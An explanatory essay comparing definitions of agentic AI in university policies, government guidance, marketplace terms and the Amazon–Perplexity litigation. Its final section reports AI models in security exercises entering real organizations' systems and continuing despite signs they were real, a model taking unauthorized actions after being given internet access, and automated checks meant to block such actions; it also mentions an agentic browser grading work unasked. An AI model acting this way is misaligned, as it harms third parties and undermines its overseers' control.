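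Iowa gives the example of Einstein AI, which is no longer available. Once such a tool has access to a course, it can reach the grades, discussion posts and class roster, so a student who lets it in exposes other students' information. An instructor who does the same could expose records that federal privacy law protects. The password policy doesn't address cheating, but Iowa separately advises instructors to state in the syllabus that agentic tools are not allowed.

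The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* restricts where people can use agentic tools. It tells them not to open Canvas, a site for course materials, quizzes and grades, with "an unapproved agentic browser or agentic tool". An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user, and the page names Comet, Atlas, Neon and Nanobrowser. A student may therefore use Comet to plan a vacation but not to open a Canvas quiz. The page also says people should consult the university's IT division before using these tools with a university account.

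This rule works even if the student never reveals a password, because it applies to the browser itself. Its weakness is that people have to know which browsers are agentic. As Missouri's page notes, companies are building the same abilities into operating systems, so a student with a new laptop might break the rule without installing anything.

### Authority to act

The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026) sorts tools by how much authority they have to act in other systems.

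| Tier | What the tool can do | Human approval | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational AI | Generate content and answer questions, with no authority to act in systems | Read-only use and recommendations | Light |
| 2. Assisted Enterprise AI | Make recommendations inside the university's software, with limited automation | A person approves | Controls on access to information |
| 3. Agentic Operational AI | Run workflows, use tools and connectors, and act wholly or partly on its own | A person approves, or the tool takes limited actions alone | Controls on actions |
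| 4. Autonomous Institutional AI | Coordinate work across several university systems with little or no human involvement | The tool acts alone | Controls on actions and executive review |

The university uses the word "agentic" from tier 3 up, where its controls shift from information to actions. Tiers 2 and 3 both include human approval, so a tool that asks permission can still be agentic. The coding assistant that asks before every edit would be in tier 3 because it can change files, although it has low action autonomy on the OECD's scale.

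A tool can also change tiers when someone turns on a new feature. St. Thomas therefore classifies tools by "enabled functionality and operational authority, not only vendor or product name". This is better than a list of approved products, but it gives administrators more to track. Two departments using the same chatbot could need different approvals if only one has connected it to other systems.

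### Rules for government staff

The Australian state of New South Wales published *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (Digital NSW, 2025) for its agencies in October 2025. The guidance defines agents broadly, as software that identifies tasks, makes decisions, acts and learns in order to achieve a goal. It distinguishes them by their autonomy from "basic systems like chatbots that only generate text". Its glossary defines "AI agent" and "agentic AI" in one entry, so a single agent counts as agentic AI.

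The guide compares three kinds of software. Traditional automation follows fixed rules, for example to send each invoice to the right office. A personal chat assistant drafts a customer e-mail, and an employee accepts or edits it. An autonomous agent might receive a complaint, judge its urgency and open a case. A person sets the agent's goals and limits and watches for problems, but approval checkpoints are optional. The governance load is therefore low for traditional automation, medium for the assistant and high for the agent.

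In Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, people set an agent's goals, so an agent that chooses its own steps is still carrying out someone's instruction. Daniel Roelink, who directs the state's Office for AI, overstates the difference between agents and other generative tools when he says in the guide that agents "don't need to be given instructions".

The guide also has a ten-item checklist for deciding whether a job needs an agent. The more items an agency ticks, the stronger the case, and an agency that ticks few should consider simpler automation or a chatbot. Some items, such as work in which each result determines the next step, do point to an agent, but others can also describe a chatbot. A chatbot that searches thousands of documents handles free-text questions and large amounts of scattered information, and may have clear targets and heavy use, so it could earn four ticks without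 taking any action.

The advice on permissions is that each agent should have a named owner, who defines what it can do alone, what needs human approval and what "must remain human-only". The agent must not be able to change those limits. Before a trial, the agency should define the agent's permissions to read, write and delete. By default, one person should own no more than three to five agents.

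This advice is voluntary, but agencies must follow the state's AI Assessment Framework, whose new version covers agentic AI, according to Public Sector Network's *AI for public servants*. Agents therefore get the same compulsory assessment as other AI.

The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* keeps every requirement of the existing technical standard for AI and adds duties that agencies "must" meet, such as making people responsible for decisions that result from agentic systems. Some of the added criteria may also apply to AI that isn't agentic. An agency that wrongly decides its tool isn't an agent still has to meet the general standard, which makes the mistake less serious.

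### One subscription under six tests

Queen's University's *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* notes that one platform now combines many functions, and that what a person gets can depend on the subscription level and the organization's settings. For example, a student might pay for a chatbot subscription with three extra features. Web search looks up public pages before the chatbot answers. Connected e-mail lets it read her university mailbox, for now without permission to send anything. Agent mode operates a browser, and she uses it to open Canvas and take a quiz. Another student with the same chatbot might have only web search.

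None of these universities has ruled on this subscription, so the table applies their wording.

| Test | Web search | Connected e-mail, reading only | Agent mode in Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Vermont: acts on the user's behalf | Probably not, since it only supports an answer | Unclear, since it reads her data but changes nothing | Yes |
| University of Vermont: continues after the first instruction | Only until the answer is ready | Only until the answer is ready | Yes |
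| University of Minnesota: calls external functions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University of Iowa: takes the student's credentials | No | Not if she authorizes the connection without sharing her password | Yes if she types in her password for it, unclear if she logs in herself |
| University of Missouri System: agentic tool in Canvas | No | No, though the advice on university accounts may apply | Yes |
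| University of St. Thomas: authority to act in systems | Tier 1 | Tier 1 because it only reads, or tier 3 because it uses a connector | Tier 3 |

Every test classifies the chatbot without these features as an ordinary generative tool, and all or nearly all of them classify agent mode as agentic. The tests differ mainly on the two features in between, and most of all on web search. Minnesota's phrase about functions covers a search, and Anthropic's 2026 definition of an agent arguably does too, but few people would say that a chatbot acted on their behalf by looking up the population of Wales. Minnesota's full definition also requires autonomy and planning, so its security office could reasonably decide that a single search doesn't count as agentic.

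If the student then changes one setting to let the chatbot send e-mail, it can act on her behalf. St. Thomas would have little reason to keep it in tier 1, even though the model, subscription and company are the same. Iowa's and Missouri's tests would give the same result as before, because the chatbot has no new password and still hasn't accessed Canvas.

### Why permission for generative AI may not cover agents

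A syllabus that says only that students may use generative AI for homework could be read literally to include agent mode, because most definitions of generative AI depend on whether a tool produces content, and agent mode runs on an LLM that writes text. The instructor was probably thinking of help with a draft. The University of Missouri System therefore suggests that teachers who allow AI for some purposes may wish to "explicitly ban these more capable tools". Teachers who do want students to use agents should ask them to keep the agents out of Canvas.

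An instructor who allows a chatbot usually expects the student to read the answer and decide what to do with it, but an agent can submit the answer before the student has read it. An agent in the student's account can also open whatever the student can, including the names of everyone in the class, while an ordinary chatbot gets only what the student pastes into it. The instructor can excuse the student from writing a first draft but can't waive the classmates' privacy.

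The United States University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* defines generative AI by the content it produces or transforms, and agentic AI by its ability to carry out multi-step tasks, call tools or take other actions with limited human intervention. Approval of a tool "does not authorize every use", and an agent that can change records, send messages, submit forms or make transactions needs explicit approval for "each action scope". For example, the financial aid office could get approval for an agent to correct addresses, but would need separate approval for an agent to email students about their loans.

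Under the same policy, students in courses whose rules don't mention AI may use approved tools for low-risk help, such as brainstorming or study questions. This default lets a student use an approved chatbot for such help, but it doesn't permit an agent to submit her work.

A ban on generative AI can have a gap too. A syllabus that forbids only AI-written text doesn't cover an agent that clicks through a multiple-choice quiz. United States University closes this gap by forbidding all AI during a quiz or examination unless the instructor expressly authorizes it.

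In June 2026, the University of Guelph in Canada replaced its 2024 guideline on generative AI with the *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026), which covers all forms of AI and adds advice on agents. The new guideline applies to agents whether or not they count as generative AI. Users still need to know which advice is meant for agents, but the guideline's description, that agents "can independently perform tasks", doesn't settle whether features like web search count as agents.

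### Marketplace terms for agents

Online shops don't control which software their customers use, so they restrict agents through their terms of use. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organization. Like the E-SIGN Act's definition of an electronic agent, this definition doesn't mention AI and would cover a short script that reorders printer paper.

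An agent may use Amazon only if it identifies itself in every request by putting "Agent/" and its name in the user agent string, a line of text that browsers send to websites to identify themselves. It must not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, or lie when asked whether it is a computer. Amazon can limit or refuse any agent at its sole discretion, even one that obeys all these rules. The clause was still in place in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* (2026).

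On March 4, 2026, Amazon extended similar rules to the businesses that sell on its site. The new seller agreement requires automated systems to identify themselves and stop on request, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*. The agreement sets conditions for agents instead of banning them all, so the headline exaggerates. Sellers still worried that the rules were too broad. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* quotes one who feared that "automated software" could include the program they use to collect new orders and send back tracking numbers.

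eBay chose a narrower test. Since February 20, 2026, it has prohibited "buy-for-me" agents and LLM-driven bots that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*. On that wording, an agent that fills a basket and leaves the customer to press the button would be allowed, although the same summary also describes the policy as a ban on all outside shopping agents. On Amazon the customer's click would make no difference, because semi-autonomous software counts as an agent.

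Both companies are building their own shopping agents. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that Amazon changed its website's code to block dozens of AI bots while it was investing in an experimental agent called "Buy for Me". Concerns about security and transparency may be genuine, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep rival agents out.

### Amazon against Perplexity

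Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, whose built-in assistant can shop for its user. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" in Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

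Customers had given Perplexity's Comet permission to use their Amazon accounts, but in March 2026 a district court held that their consent did not count as authorization from Amazon, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. The court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' accounts. An appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

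On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the judges, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges therefore concluded that the customer accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

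The ruling is narrow. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges decided that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims and sent the case back to the district court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that no earlier decision had settled the question. The result could differ for an agent that runs on its developer's own servers and logs in from there, because the developer's computers would then be contacting the shop.

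The ruling also left Amazon free to set terms for its site. On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The remaining dispute is therefore largely about Amazon's Conditions of Use, which define an agent broadly. Comet's assistant can be a mere tool under the hacking law and still be an "Agent" under the contract, which requires only semi-autonomous action.

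Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, the day before. Customers saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords kept in secure storage without seeing them. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

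### What a university or a site can detect

Amazon's technical requirements show that a website can look for agents by checking the name a program gives, the speed and pattern of its clicks, and its response to a puzzle or a direct question. The name is reliable only if the agent's developer is honest, and a developer can disguise the other signs. Amazon detected Muse even though it complained that Muse didn't identify itself, so a large company evidently has other ways to detect agents.

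It is harder for a course site to tell an agent from a student when the agent runs in the student's own browser. If an agentic browser opens Canvas the way Comet opens Amazon, the requests come from the student's computer under the student's login, as they would if she were clicking. The University of Missouri System describes several demonstrations. In one, David Wiley had OpenAI's agent sign in to Canvas, find what was due, complete a quiz and write a short assignment. In another, Comet reportedly started grading students' work and writing feedback without being asked. Missouri concludes that teachers of purely online courses can no longer be sure that a human did the work.

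Missouri's suggested defenses don't rely on Canvas to recognize an agent. Missouri recommends Honorlock, which monitors students during online tests, and LockDown Browser, which restricts what else the computer can do during classroom tests. It also suggests paper tests and short recordings in which students explain how they worked through a problem. Campus IT departments may block agentic software on university-owned computers, but this doesn't cover students' own laptops, where most students are likely to do their homework.

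Evidence examined afterwards is also weak. United States University doesn't accept an AI-detection score as the sole evidence of misconduct, and it treats automated signals from exam monitoring, such as unusual eye movements, as inconclusive. Its investigators look at drafts, sources and the student's own explanation. These can show that a student doesn't understand her essay, but rarely whether she pasted it in from a chatbot or an agent submitted it.

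Universities therefore often fall back on account security rules. A rule against sharing passwords already exists, applies to everyone and doesn't require anyone to define an agent. Unlike a rule about honest work, it also protects other students' information. A university can enforce it against the use of a service like Einstein AI without proving who wrote the homework, though it still has to show that the student shared her login.

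Browser agents weaken this approach because a student can log in herself and then let the agent take over. Iowa's wording doesn't clearly cover a student who shares her session but not her password. The University of Vermont has a stronger rule that treats an agent's acts as the user's own, so the university doesn't need to find out whether a person or a program deleted a file. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about the customer who uses Comet.

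Treating an agent's acts as the user's own works when the agent deletes files or makes unwanted purchases, because it settles who is responsible. It doesn't work for a quiz. Vermont can hold a student responsible for everything her agent submits, but her instructor still needs to know whether she could have answered the questions herself.

### What a clear rule has to specify

Words such as "agentic tool" cause most of the trouble in the subscription example, since people can disagree about whether search or connected e-mail qualifies. A rule is easier to follow if it specifies the action, the access, the approval and the duration:

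- The action is what the software may do, such as read, draft, send, submit or buy. New South Wales's division into reading, writing and deleting is a good start, but it would need "send" and "buy" as well.
- The access is the set of accounts, files and sites that the software may use, and whether it may work in a session that the user has opened.
- The approval is who must agree, and whether they do so before each action or once for a whole task.
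- The duration is when the permission ends. Vermont removes access at the end of the task, and Minnesota's practice of reviewing changed products supplies another natural end date.

For the student's course, the rule could be: "Until the end of term, you may let an approved assistant read the course calendar and add deadlines to your own calendar. You must confirm each entry. It may not open quizzes, assignments or the class list, and it may not submit anything." She can follow this rule without knowing whether her chatbot is an agent. The rule doesn't cover web search, which doesn't involve the course site, so the instructor would address that in the ordinary policy on writing with AI.

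A rule like this makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it can't guarantee compliance, because Canvas may not be able to detect whether a student or her agent opened the quiz.

The user's permission also may not be enough. A shopper can tell an agent to buy one box of printer paper for under $20, from one store, by Friday, and to ask before paying. That instruction covers all four points, but if the store is Amazon, the agent still needs Amazon's consent.

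## Cases on which the definitions disagree

Many laws and policies depend on what counts as an agent, though a shopper can give one precise instructions without knowing the definition. The table applies the rival definitions of generative and agentic AI to the same eight systems.

The chatbot that searches the web can look things up but can't change anything. The fixed workflow uses an LLM to write each message, which ordinary code then sends. The coding agent works on a bug overnight. The game player is DeepMind's Atari program. The team consists of LLM agents whose only tool is messaging one another. The last column uses the OECD's four levels of action autonomy.

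| System | Generative by learning | Generative by output | Agentic by tool loop | Agentic by coordination | Agentic by degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that deletes mail | Yes with naive Bayes, no with logistic regression | No | No | No | High |
| LLM that returns only a label | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Text-only chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | None, apart from the search |
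| Fixed workflow that sends e-mail | Yes | Yes | No | No | High |
| Coding agent that runs unattended | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless it uses sub-agents | High |
| Game player with no language model | No | No | Yes, unless the definition requires an LLM | No | High |
| Team that only exchanges messages | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | None outside the team |

For the LLMs, "yes" in the first column refers to the base model, before any reinforcement learning. The two definitions of generative AI can disagree only on the systems in the first two rows. Those systems may have learned what e-mails or documents look like, but their users see only a label or a filtered inbox.

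The definitions of agentic AI disagree much more. They all exclude the text-only chatbot and the LLM that returns a label, but they disagree on the other six cases. The coordination test produces the strangest result. The team passes, although it can't affect anything outside its own conversation, while a coding agent that can rewrite a company's software fails if it works alone. The OECD's scale rates the spam filter as highly as the coding agent because neither waits for a person. Mitchell and colleagues' scale would rate the filter lower, because its model only chooses between two branches that a programmer wrote.

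The team is also hard to classify by its tools. Anthropic counts messages to other agents among the actions that make a system an agent, so the team qualifies under its 2026 definition. Osmond and Jego think that models which only pass messages may have very little real-world agency. But in the risk framework by Liu and colleagues, an agent that "orchestrates agent fleets" gets the top score for control over other agents, which is enough for the high-risk tier. A coordinator of many message-only agents could therefore be in the same tier as an agent that moves money.

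Most of the disagreements in the table come from three questions: whether a label describes a model or the system around it, whether there is a point at which a system becomes an agent, and whether to judge a system by what it can do or by what it is allowed to do.

### Does the label belong to the model or the system?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and a choice of tools, and handle loosely worded tasks. Of the eight systems in the table, probably only the coding agent would meet these conditions. It too would be excluded if it could only write code, because the Index covers general-purpose products.

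Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but they differ widely in autonomy. According to the AI Agent Index website, chat agents work at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms are at levels 1 and 2 while a company is designing an agent, and at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running.

ChatGPT Agent, which is built on OpenAI's models, asks its user to approve sensitive steps such as a checkout, and Staufer and colleagues place it at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze is also built on OpenAI's models, but it lets a business create agents that start when a customer record changes, and these can reach level 5. Even within one chat window, the level can range from 1 when ChatGPT answers a question to 4 when it acts on websites, so users may not realize which requests will have effects outside the chat.

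This is good evidence that "agentic" describes a system, but it is not a controlled comparison. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behavior. Two products that use the same family of models may also use different versions. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries but sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a more direct method, which scores the code that runs a model without running the agent. This method assumes that autonomy is largely a property of that code. Researchers could test the assumption by running several models under the same code, and one model under several versions of the code. If the score predicted how independently each combination behaved, regardless of the model, there would be little reason to call a model itself agentic.

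The model would probably make some difference. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model that asked less often would work more independently in the same software. Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", meaning that the model, the product's design and the user's supervision all contribute to it. On this view, even the system is too broad a unit to classify. In the student's subscription, for example, one setting changed what her chatbot could do.

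An experiment could show how much each part contributes, but lawmakers would still have to choose whom to make responsible. Questions about training data concern the model, so its developer has to answer them, but that developer can't know that a customer has connected the model to a payment system. Companies' safety documents often cover only the model. Staufer and colleagues found public information for only 105 of the 240 safety entries in the Index, and only four of the 30 products had a safety report about the agent itself.

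### Is there a threshold?

Osmond and Jego set the threshold at a loop with tools. Anthropic found wide variation past that point when it measured how long Claude Code works on each turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, so by then one turn in a thousand lasted at least 60 times as long as the median turn.

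The increase was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that users' trust and choice of tasks contributed to it along with the models' abilities. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. These changes don't suggest a duration at which a tool becomes something else.

Users' supervision also changed gradually, though not in one direction. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Autonomy therefore rises with experience when measured by approvals but falls when measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. The figures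 could also reflect who keeps using the product, since people who dislike it are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from systems built by its business customers. Claude classified each call from its context, since privacy rules prevented staff from reading the data. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The figures for involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

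Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the two scores often differed. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A threshold based on autonomy alone could therefore cover the reminders and miss the medical records.

Requiring a person's approval also distinguishes systems less clearly than it seems to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers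 weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, many people at the OECD's "low" level, in which a person approves each action, evidently approve out of habit.

Anthropic used these results to justify a product change. On August 14, 2026, it began opening new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. The change did not require a new model, but it moved Claude Code from low to medium or high on the OECD's scale, which counts only human approval. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it run longer, so outside researchers should repeat the experiment.

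Reviewing every action may soon become impractical anyway. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, Anthropic's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an unusually heavy user of its own product, so other employers are probably well behind.

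These data can't show whether Osmond and Jego's claim is right, because every system in them already uses tools. The Claude Code figures and Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people also cover only interactive sessions, so they may miss agents that run on a schedule with nobody present.

A better test would include chatbots and fixed workflows, and compare how often each kind of system causes damage that someone has to repair. If damage rose sharply once a model could choose its own tool calls, the loop would be a natural threshold. If it rose gradually with the number of calls or the value of what they affect, people would have to choose a cutoff.

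The Index uses both kinds of cutoff. Its minimum of three tool calls is arbitrary, since nothing special happens between the second call and the third. Write access is a clearer condition because it concerns whether an agent can change anything. Even with perfect data, the right cutoff would depend on its purpose. Staufer and colleagues wanted to study the most significant agents in depth, so a high cutoff suited them. A university protecting its class lists needs a much lower one, since an agent that cannot change a record can still copy it.

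### What a system can do and what it may do

The spam filter has very little ability, but it has permission to delete mail. The LLM that returns a label can write essays, but the software around it would not show them to anyone. Definitions based on ability count the LLM as generative and might ignore the filter, while rules based on permission cover the filter and might ignore the LLM.

Some security tests that went wrong in 2026 show how ability and permission interact. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its models got into other organizations' real systems during exercises. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None specified which systems belonged to the exercise. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work.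 A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

"Permission" could mean several things here. The network settings allowed the models to reach the internet, although according to the prompts they couldn't, and the owners of the affected systems hadn't given permission. Someone who classified the tests from the prompts would have called them closed simulations, but someone who checked the network would have disagreed. Feng and colleagues think their highest level of autonomy may be justified in closed simulations. Under the coordination definition, none of the tested systems was agentic AI, because each run used a single copy of a model working alone.

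Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they continued despite signs that the systems were real.

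To study that, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they received. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when it was given signs that nobody had authorized the action. Claude Mythos 5 changed little until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A third model, used only for internal research, had stopped in the original run once it recognized that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

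Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The scenario was the same for all three, so the difference came from the models. The result may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

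A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows that deliberately giving permission isn't enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and that it then took a series of unauthorized actions. Permission to use the internet doesn't include permission to use everything on it, but a network connection doesn't specify which uses are allowed.

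Companies increasingly rely on software to make such distinctions. Anthropic ran Claude Code's automated check on the records of three of the incidents, during which the check had not been active. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise, which the check is instructed not to block. Unlike a disconnected cable, which stops every model equally, a limit that depends on another model's judgment varies with what the agent does and how the situation looks.

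Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has agreed to give the evaluation group METR wide access for an independent investigation. A fuller experiment would give several models the same task and separately vary what the software allows and what the instructions forbid. The reruns suggest that a regulator can't yet classify an agent by its instructions, because models don't reliably obey written limits. The same kind of warning changed one model's behavior much more than another's.

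The meaning of permission a rule should use depends on the rule's purpose, so no experiment can decide it. A security team choosing where to run an agent should go by what the software can technically reach, since this sets the worst case. A court deciding who should pay for the damage also needs to know what the instructions said and what the system's owner had allowed. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release can't rely on either kind of permission, because it doesn't control how every customer will connect the model. It has to consider what the model could do if someone else's limits failed.
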